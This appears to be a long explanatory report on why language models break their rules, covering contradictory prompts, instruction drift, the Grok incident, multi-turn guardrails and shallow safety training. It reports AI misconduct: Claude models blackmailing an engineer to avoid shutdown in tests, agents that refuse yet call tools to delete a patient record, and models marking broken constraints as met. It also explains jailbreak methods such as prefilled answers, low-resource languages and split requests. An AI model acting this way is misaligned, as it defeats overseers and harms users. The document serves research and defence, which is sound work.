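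The guide then makes two corrections to the prompt, but one of them leaves the contradiction in place. The assistant now books urgent patients "after informing" them, which OpenAI presents as consistent with the consent rule. But the assistant can inform a patient without getting her consent or recording it in her chart.

The other correction is better because it adds an explicit exception. Under the original prompt, the assistant had to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but also had to direct emergencies to 911 immediately. OpenAI added an instruction to skip the lookup in an emergency, so it is clear which rule takes priority in that case.

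The consent rule needs the same treatment. The operator could write that in urgent cases without recorded consent, the assistant should hold the earliest slot for twenty minutes, ask the patient to confirm, and alert a nurse if the patient doesn't reply. The operator would also have to delete the instruction to book without contacting the patient. The assistant might still disobey, but it would have only one instruction to follow, and the operator could check whether it complied.

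Standard text copied from elsewhere can undo this. The same guide offers a paragraph for making GPT-5 more persistent, which tells the model not to ask people to confirm its assumptions. If an operator pasted that paragraph into the scheduling prompt, it would discourage the model from asking the question that the patient needs to hear.

### What models do with two equal instructions

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles in one system prompt, such as buyer and seller, without saying which took priority. The models did 20 ordinary tasks for each of eight pairs of roles, including advising on betting a day's income at the races. Another language model labelled the replies.

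In 45% of replies, the models followed one role and dropped the other. They compromised in 30%, kept the two roles separate in 23% and refused in 2%. When the researchers asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict 96% of the time, but half of the replies to ordinary tasks never mentioned it. The compromises often favoured one role. With the buyer and seller roles, 62% of them leaned towards the buyer and only 30% were balanced.

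The way the prompt combined the roles also affected the outcomes. Lee and colleagues compared them using total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of outcomes have identical proportions and 1 when they don't overlap. The distance averaged 0.283 between three ways of combining the roles, compared with 0.032 between simple rewordings of one of those ways. Models took one side more often when the prompt blended both sets of traits into a single description without naming the roles.

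Opposing roles leave some room for compromise, but an email cannot have both exactly five sentences and at least ten. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictions of this second kind to user requests. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned conflicts most often, but still in only 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36% of cases, and in 9% it mentioned the conflict but chose for itself. Both models were good at spotting conflicts when that was their only task.

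An operator could tell the model to look for conflicts and ask about them. When He and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of requests with a conflict, up from 1%. But it also asked on 40% of requests without one, and the other three models did so on 22% to 53% of them. If 5% of requests contained a conflict, only about 11% of GPT-4o's questions would be justified.

A system prompt changes much less often than the requests it governs, so it makes more sense to check it for contradictions before launch and after each edit than on every request. A false alarm then takes up a few minutes of an editor's time. OpenAI offers a tool for this, and its *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer* lists contradictions among the flaws the tool removes. Removing a contradiction means choosing which instruction to keep, so the operator still needs to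 read what the tool kept.

### Long lists of rules

Adding rules can make a model follow a smaller share of them, even when the rules are compatible. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored reports from a 2025 benchmark in which 24 model configurations had to include a list of keywords. Every configuration followed at least 92% of the instructions when there were 10 keywords, but with 500 the best followed 69% and the worst 7%.

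Few operators write 500 rules, but small error rates add up with far fewer. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and its errors are independent, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. At 98% per rule, it would follow all 10 rules 82% of the time, but all 160 only 4% of the time. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with 10 to 160 rules. The share of replies that followed every rule fell as the number of rules grew.

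Findings differ on which rules models follow least reliably. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), models followed the first rules almost perfectly, and losses in compliance grew by a factor of about 1.7 each time a rule's position in the list doubled. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) also found that most models favoured early rules, but Claude and Gemini models favoured later ones.

The results for contradictory rules are just as mixed. Laddha and colleagues found that models usually followed the first of two conflicting lines in a message, He and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow a rule if it came later, and Lee and colleagues found that order made little difference. These studies used different models and kinds of rule. An operator therefore can't rely on moving the more important rule to the top or bottom to settle a contradiction.

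Some rules also conflict with habits from the model's training. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an assistant that helps people reflect. Its behaviour changed in line with rules that a program could check by counting, such as length limits. But it praised or validated people in 84% of its turns despite a mild caution against doing so, and in 52% under a firmer one. An instruction to challenge people had no effect. The two prompts went to different groups of people, so the firmer wording may not explain the whole drop. Several studies reviewed by Neumann and colleagues similarly found that models follow values their developers built in, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values that others specify.

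### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. xAI had both developed the model and written its system prompt, so a rule ranking the developer above the operator could not have helped.

*Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's explanation in full. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other software mistakenly added eleven outdated instructions to Grok's. The outdated instructions stayed active for about 16 hours, until xAI disabled Grok on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day. xAI blamed three of them, which told Grok to speak bluntly even if that offended politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human.

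An instruction to match a thread's tone conflicts with any rule against hateful replies when the thread is hateful. According to xAI, the added lines led Grok to prioritize earlier posts in the thread over its "core values". The added text also contradicted itself, because another line required Grok to stick to truth-seeking and neutrality.

xAI reported that it had found the three lines through ablations, meaning tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes, but it published no results from them. It deleted the added instructions, restructured the code and re-ran the threads that had set off the bad replies. It also introduced more monitoring and more checks before release.

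At the time, outsiders could not see any of the added lines, only Grok's public system prompt, which had changed separately. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that a weekend update added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if Grok could substantiate them. xAI removed that line on Tuesday, 8 July. xAI's later explanation does not mention the line, and because both changes were in force at once, outsiders could not tell how much each contributed.

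Outsiders also had reasons to doubt that Grok had merely echoed other people's posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) noted that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) reported that the historian Angus Johnston called xAI's account "easily falsified". Before xAI published its full explanation, Solomon Messing of New York University told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely cause than the line in the public prompt. xAI maintains that the underlying model was not at fault, but outsiders could not check this.

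Tests by the New York Times confirm that editing Grok's prompt changed its answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI's updates had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the test questions by 11 July, though it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. It is therefore plausible that a few lines had a large effect, but the tests can't show which lines caused the hateful posts.

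xAI had already promised to review changes to the prompt. In May, after what it called an "unauthorized modification" made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, the company announced that employees would no longer be able to edit the prompt without review, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts. A letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), asked which checks xAI had actually introduced. By xAI's account, the July instructions came from other code, so a review limited to edits of the prompt itself would have missed them. Operators need to check the complete text that the model receives.

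### What developers' published rules prescribe

Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, resembles OpenAI's Model Spec in letting the developer's firmest rules override the operator's. For example, Claude should by default point people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the operator has written. A scheduling assistant built on Claude should therefore tell someone in a life-threatening emergency to call 911 before it looks up their profile, even if the operator forgot to add that exception.

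A conflict between two rules from the same operator is harder to resolve. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, a later message overrides an earlier one of equal rank, but this doesn't help when both rules are in the same system prompt. The model then has to infer what the operator most likely wanted.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should lean towards the more cautious of two conflicting operator instructions. That would settle the conflict in a prompt that both allows and forbids swearing. The rule is less useful for the patient with the infected hand, because waiting protects her right to decide and booking protects her health.

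There is little direct evidence that models follow these rules. Even after Guo and colleagues trained it, GPT-5-Mini sometimes let the operator's instructions override OpenAI's own. Lee and colleagues came closest to testing Anthropic's tie-breaker for rules of equal rank, using a pair of "helpful" and "cautious" roles, but none of their five models was a Claude model. The study by He and colleagues did include Claude models, but they all predate the January 2026 constitution. Most of the contradictions in that study also concerned content, wording or format, where neither option is clearly more cautious.

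Newer models may check with the user more often. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. In the scheduling example, though, the operator's intent is unclear, not the patient's. The operator would have to test the assistant on an urgent patient without recorded consent to find out what it does.

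## When rules weaken over a long conversation

Because of instruction drift, an assistant that handles the urgent patient correctly in its first reply may go wrong in its fortieth, even though the system prompt remains unchanged in the model's input.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this drift by making two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One prompt might require joyful replies, and the other might require replies in French. After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the incoming message with a test question, and used a short program to score whether the answer followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompt less and less as the rounds went on, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models are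 now obsolete, so the speed of the drift matters less than its cause.

### Why an instruction loses its effect

As a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the next one. These weights are called attention, and they add up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t tokens of conversation would receive a share of

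P / (P + t)

A 200-token prompt would get half of the attention after 200 tokens of conversation, but only 5% after 3,800.

Real models spread attention unevenly. Li and colleagues tracked one of the many units that compute attention in a small LLaMA2 model. The system prompt's share of that unit's attention stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Attention and compliance fell together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. But increasing attention to the system prompt balanced compliance and general performance better than repeating the prompt before every user message.

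In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) tested the explanation more directly on small open models. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same text, and measured how far apart the model's internal vectors were after t tokens. Any difference had to come from the prompts, and it shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in most layers. When α is 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference.

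Attention weights alone were a poor guide to this fading, because models put a lot of attention on tokens that carry no useful information, and later tokens can pass on what they took from the prompt. Xiang also tried giving the prompt extra weight. This tended to raise compliance in multi-turn conversations, but it also made models echo the instruction. Increasing the extra weight as the conversation grew worked no better than keeping it constant. Attention to the prompt evidently matters, but dilution alone doesn't explain the fading.

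In a real conversation, the prompt also influences the model indirectly through the replies it has already shaped. An assistant told to write in French will soon have written a page of French, and a model that continues the pattern will keep writing French. The same tendency can work against a rule. Once the billing assistant has given one holiday tip, it may follow that example in later replies.

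Li and colleagues found some evidence of such imitation. Their chatbot gradually began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the other's messages.

Another plausible cause is training on short dialogues. A model trained on few long conversations has little chance to learn that a rule given at the beginning still applies at the end. Neither Li and colleagues nor Xiang varied the length of the training dialogues, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

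### Breaking a rule while able to repeat it

Rules can also lose their effect long before a conversation becomes long. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, introduced DriftBench, a test in which models develop research proposals from 38 written briefs. Each brief has five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample size, and several forbidden approaches. Seven models worked under four conditions:

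- Single-shot: the model writes one proposal.
- Neutral: the conversation has six turns, and the user only writes "Continue."
- Pressure: the conversation has six turns, and the user keeps asking for improvements, such as more novelty or another component.
- Checkpointed: the user applies the same pressure, but the model also reviews the brief after the second and fourth turns.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the final proposals from 0 to 4 on how well they kept to the constraints. The average fell from 3.77 for single-shot proposals to 3.45 under pressure. Scores under pressure were about a third of a point lower than in neutral conversations of the same length, so the number of turns cannot explain the whole drop.

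After each of the first five turns, Kruthof made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model to restate the brief's objective, constraints and forbidden approaches. The answer never entered the real conversation. The "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of pressure runs in which the final proposal stretched or broke at least one hard constraint, although the model's last restatement was at least 80% accurate. Kruthof calculated it with two different judges:

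| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The judges disagree so much because most proposals scored either 3 or 4, and only a 4 counts as compliant. By Opus's scores, 91% of the runs counted as failures had only stretched a constraint. Human raters checked 109 proposals and found an outright violation in 7.7% of the single-shot ones and 36.6% of those written under pressure. These figures are a better guide to serious failures than either column of the table.

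The rates also include constraints that a proposal failed to meet from the start. When Opus scored Gemini Flash-Lite's proposals turn by turn, 42.1% of the first proposals already fell short. This rose to 78.9% after a single request for improvement and 86.8% by the fifth turn. About half of the final rate was therefore present before any drift could occur. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 21.1% in the same test.

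Every model could restate its brief well enough in every pressure run, once Kruthof had repeated some tests in which a length limit had cut off Gemini Pro's answers. The brief is still in the text, and a request to restate it directs the model to it. But a request for more novelty directs the model elsewhere, so the constraint can have too little influence on the proposal even when it is fully available.

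Simple forgetting therefore can't explain the failures. Even the longest conversation took up only 6.3% of the amount of text the model could read at once. But saying that the model "knows" a rule overstates what the test measures, because a model that can repeat a rule on request has not necessarily checked its proposal against it.

The models' own checklists suggest that they often failed to make this comparison correctly. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which one of the five commercial models departed from a constraint. The model's final checklist mentioned that constraint in 229 of them, marked it as met in 223 and never flagged it as broken. An operator who asks an assistant whether it is still following its rules may get a list that states the rules correctly but wrongly marks them as met, so it is safer to check the work itself.

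Kruthof acknowledges that some of these failures may come from a model adapting to the user's latest request rather than from drift. But models differed widely under identical requests, which suggests that this isn't the only cause. Models also failed to satisfy 19.8% of resource limits but only 2.5% of prohibitions, so a billing-only rule would probably hold up better than a budget.

Reviewing the brief helped some models. It cut the rate for Qwen3-235B from 55.4% to 36.0%, but Llama's only from 93.4% to 92.1%.

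### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured drift as the distance between a model's predictions and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the original goal. If q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to the next token y, and p(y) is the reference model's probability, the distance at turn t is

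Dₜ = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Dongre and colleagues then described how it changes from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic tendency to move closer to or further from the reference, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is positive at small distances and negative at large ones, drift settles around a level D*, where the two tendencies balance. To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes:

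Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ, which gives D* = −a / b

The test was a rewriting task that required three bullet points, a formal tone and a fixed length. Over eight turns, the user asked for a more conversational style, a personal anecdote and other changes that conflicted with these rules. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the estimated D* was about 20.4. Reminders lowered it to 17.6. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, however, the estimated D* rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

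The distance did not keep growing, but the fitted line is weak evidence that a force pulls the model back. Even without such a force, b would be about −1 if the distance varied at random around a fixed average, and three of the six published estimates are within 0.05 of −1.

In a more realistic test, three models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal. Reminders after a few turns reduced the average distance by 6% to 12%. Another model rated how well the customers kept to their goals, and its average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 without reminders to 3.3–3.4 with them. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit on two successive turns, then kept to it again after a reminder.

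These results are compatible with DriftBench's. Dongre and colleagues measured distance from another model's wording, and a model can stay at a constant distance while breaking the same rule on every turn. Gemini Flash-Lite did roughly this in DriftBench. Its compliance fell mostly on the second turn and then levelled off, although its proposals kept getting more complicated.

The studies differ more on how much reminders help. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested their effect on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages, half from the student. Four models rated how strongly the student's recent messages showed symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54.

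Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Sending reminders only when the ratings had dropped worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule.

Specific corrections were much more effective. The decline slowed by 87% when another model examined the ratings and wrote an instruction about the behaviours that had faded. The same rating scale guided the corrections and measured their success, so they would probably look less effective on an independent test. None of the methods stopped the drift completely.

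Leins and colleagues suggest why drift levelled off in the earlier study but not in theirs. A shop assistant's questions keep bringing a customer back to her goal, whereas a friend's questions about school may not remind the model that the student has ADHD. They did not test this explanation. If they are right, the billing-only rule should hold best while customers keep asking about bills and be weakest after a long digression.

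### Refusals that do not last

A broken word limit is rarely dangerous, but the same weakness matters more when the model has refused a harmful request and the conversation continues.

This is a particular problem for agents, which act by calling tools. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested seven older models by giving them access to files and asking them to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in words, but four of those, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, still called tools. In one published example, the agent objected that the deletion was unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and then tried to run code to remove the record.

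The surrounding software prompted the agent for its next action for up to ten turns and did not end the task when the agent refused.

The experiment is too small to show how common this is. It used one malicious task, and the reported comparison had one run per model. Any tool call also counted as a failure, even one that only read a file. The experiment still shows why a transcript full of refusals is poor evidence that an agent did no harm.

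Yu and colleagues propose a separate check that compares each action the agent attempts with what it has already refused, and ends the run if the two conflict. When they replayed the recorded failures, the check flagged every unsafe call before the call ran. But the check reused the detection logic from their scoring program, so it was almost bound to succeed. A refusal wouldn't mislead Anthropic's classifier for coding actions either, because that classifier never reads the assistant's prose.

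Trained refusals can also weaken in ordinary chat. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happens.

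In response, OpenAI announced a week later in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls. It later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

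OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes made by May 2026. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs when interpreting a later request that might look harmless by itself. OpenAI also added "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another. A separate model writes these notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

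In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The post doesn't give the rates before or after, so outsiders can't tell how often the safeguards still fail in long conversations. These tests must have been harder than the earlier ones or different in some other way, because a rate of 95% can't rise by 50%.

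### Harm spread over several messages

A conversation can also become harmful without any rule weakening. Suppose someone asks the billing assistant about another customer, first which district she lives in, then where she works, and later which evenings she is usually out. Each answer reveals little, but together they could help a stalker find her.

A filter that reads each turn alone will miss this. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, express the problem in terms of scores. Let g(tᵢ) be the risk score of turn i by itself, and τ the filter's threshold. The filter lets a harmful conversation through whenever

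g(tᵢ) < τ for every turn i

If a filter scores each turn separately with a threshold of 0.5, eight turns that each score 0.2 all pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch them, but it would also catch every ordinary question that scores 0.2.

A conversation-level filter uses earlier turns as well as the latest one. The simplest version has a guard model reread the whole conversation after each turn, but the total text it reads grows quickly. Over eight turns of equal length, the guard would read 36 turns' worth of text instead of eight.

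Mishra and colleagues built an alternative that needs less computation, a small neural network called CRA-Net. It tracks how far the topic has moved from where it started, how much sensitive information the assistant has revealed, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. To test it, they created CRA-Bench, whose first version has 1,200 synthetic conversations with eight user turns each. Half are harmful, and each type of harmful conversation has harmless counterparts on similar topics. In the harmful ones, the user splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, gradually wears down the assistant's refusals, or collects personal details.

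The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. CRA-Net's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829 after a language model reworded the templates behind the conversations, so CRA-Net had partly learned the templates' original phrasing. A version trained to ignore the type of attack had an AUROC of 0.919 on both the original and the reworded conversations.

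A turn-by-turn measure of topic change scored only 0.616 on the reworded set, but this is a weak baseline. Mishra and colleagues did not test a real guard model on each turn alone, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much harm such a guard would miss.

Guard models that read the whole conversation did very well on an extended synthetic set with five types of attack, where Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 and Qwen3Guard 0.992. On 750 human-written attacks mixed with 222 ordinary chats, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and the better version of CRA-Net 0.929, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. Llama Guard 3's drop suggests that a model that scores well on synthetic conversations may not do so on real ones.

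CRA-Net also did poorly on types of attack absent from its training. When trained on four of the five types and tested on the fifth, its better version averaged 0.647. It scored 0.259 on requests split into pieces, which means it usually rated the harmless conversations as more dangerous than the attacks.

Choosing a threshold was harder still. Mishra and colleagues set one meant to catch 90% of the synthetic attacks. At that threshold, the original CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the attacks written by people. In a separate test, a threshold chosen the same way flagged 80% of ordinary multi-turn chats. An operator would need to set the threshold using conversations from its own product, including some harmful ones, which it may not have.

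## Refusals trained into the model

If a customer asks the phone company's billing assistant how to break into a house, it will almost certainly refuse, even though its system prompt doesn't mention burglary. It would probably refuse without any system prompt, because the model's developer trained it to.

A language model does not start out refusing harmful requests. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to continue text of every kind, so it tends to follow a question with an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, which had only been pretrained, on 330 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the chat version, which Meta had also trained for safety, gave none.

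Developers usually teach refusal from examples and then from feedback. Each example pairs a harmful request x with a suitable refusal r, and training adjusts the model to reduce

−log π(r | x)

where π(r | x) is the probability that the model gives to that refusal. This quantity falls as the refusal becomes more likely. In the feedback stage, the model writes its own answers, people or another model judge them, and further training makes the well-rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers also include harmless requests, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

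Training makes the model more likely to refuse requests like those in the examples, but doesn't give it a rule to look up. Harmful answers become rare but remain possible. Beam, an open-weight model, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It therefore failed to refuse or redirect about one harmful request in nine, and failed to help with almost one harmless request in five.

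The same model can give both safe and unsafe answers to the same harmful request. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) drew eight answers to each harmful request from models trained to reason about safety. For many of the requests that a model had answered unsafely when it replied only once, more than half of the eight answers were safe.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

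The usual explanation of why trained refusals fail comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who named two causes.

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, but these objectives can compete. Someone can exploit this by surrounding a harmful request with harmless-looking rules about style or format that an ordinary refusal would break. To refuse, the model has to disregard the kind of instruction it was rewarded for following in training. Wei and colleagues checked that the rules themselves made the difference by reversing one set so that it no longer discouraged refusals. GPT-4 then complied with none of the harmful requests.

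Mismatched generalization means that a model can understand kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. Pretraining includes far more languages, formats and codes than safety training does, so the model may understand an unusual request well enough to answer it but not have learned to refuse requests in that form.

Languages provide a simple measure of this. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports how often three small models complied with the same 572 harmful requests in 14 languages, including these four:

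| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

A guard model classified the replies after they were translated back into English. Translation errors may have distorted some classifications, but they are unlikely to explain differences this large.

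Safety training can also miss a whole way of using a model. Nearly all of Anthropic's training of its Claude 4 models against harmful behaviour took place in chats without tools. In fictional tests where the models could use tools, they sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to the gap in training. Adding tool descriptions to the training chats substantially reduced the misconduct, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. A similar gap may explain why some agents in Yu and colleagues' experiment refused in words to delete a patient's record and then called tools anyway.

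Wei and colleagues used attacks built on these two weaknesses to get GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to answer all 32 requests in a set drawn from the companies' own safety testing. They counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Both models are now obsolete, so the reason the attacks worked matters more than the success rate. Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between goals comes from what developers train for, and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training has to cover.

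Competing objectives explain many failures under contradictory instructions, because a user's demand can create a conflict between the model's training to obey and its training to refuse. They explain less about a system prompt that requires both fifty-word replies and full explanations, since both rules fall under the same objective of following instructions. Mismatched generalization explains failures under distribution shift, and may partly explain why refusals weaken in long conversations if safety training consisted mostly of short ones.

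Attackers can exploit both weaknesses, but a prompt injection may succeed without either. An attacker can plant a request for something harmless in an invoice, and the model's mistake is then to take instructions from someone without the authority to give them. The two weaknesses also don't explain why a model retrained for another purpose starts answering a request it used to refuse.

### The first few words

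A refusal can depend heavily on how the reply begins. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model, which had received no safety training, start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help.

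Safety training could therefore appear to work while changing little beyond the opening words of an answer. To check this, Qi and colleagues compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's at each token of a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dongre and colleagues also used for drift. The two models differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

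A model trained this way may fail to refuse once a harmful answer has been started for it. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x shows how training can leave this weakness. If h₁ is the answer's first token and h₂… is everything after it, then

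π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂… | x, h₁)

Training can make harmful answers very unlikely just by making the model less likely to start one, even if it would still almost always continue one it had started. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. During feedback, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the bad openings that a judge could penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to the fact that each new token a language model generates tends to be consistent with what it has already written.

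Qi and colleagues tried to correct this with 256 "recovery examples", in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They mixed these with harmless requests, so that the model would keep its usual answers to them. The results on the 330 harmful requests were as follows:

| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
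| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changing how the software samples words | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Adding automatically optimized text to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model became only slightly less helpful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the largest gains came in the tests most similar to the recovery examples, and attacks with optimized text still succeeded half as often as before. The experiment also covered only one small model from 2023.

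Newer methods train the model to assess a request in writing before deciding whether to refuse it. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model with this training differed from one without it throughout the assessment, and most near the decision. The paper still describes current models' safety training as shallow, but it bases this on Qi and colleagues' 2024 findings, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

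Models seem to retain the information they would need to recover late in a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers. The model's internal vectors at that marker differed between harmful and harmless answers, and the difference became clearer the further the answer had gone.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

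Operators can customise a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. The phone company might use thousands of past conversations about bills. This training could weaken the model's refusals even if nothing in the conversations encourages it to help burglars.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early demonstration that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. After one pass through a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 31.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. When 250 examples of safe behaviour were mixed in, the rate rose only to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples brought no further improvement, with a rate of 22.1%.

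Cao, Lyu and colleagues studied the effect on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models, using only harmless data, and tested each version on 288 harmful requests. Compliance with these requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions.

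The effect depended on the type of data. Two collections of general instructions each raised compliance by a median of 22 points, and one of coding instructions raised it by 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions usually changed it by only a few points, but the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Repeated runs with the same model and data differed by up to 26 points. An operator therefore needs to test its assistant after every retraining, even if the training setup stays the same.

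A model that refuses less may have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. They fitted the probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. But at the last position before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. Separation fell further in versions whose compliance had risen more.

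A probe can show what information the vectors contain, but not whether the model uses it, so these results don't prove what caused the extra compliance. They fit Qi and colleagues' findings, because the model generates the first token of its answer at this position.

Protecting the opening words of a model's answers during fine-tuning can help preserve its refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they limited how far its predictions for the first five tokens could move, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and its summaries scored almost as well. The limits reduced performance more on maths problems, where accuracy was 37.4% with them and 41.7% without.

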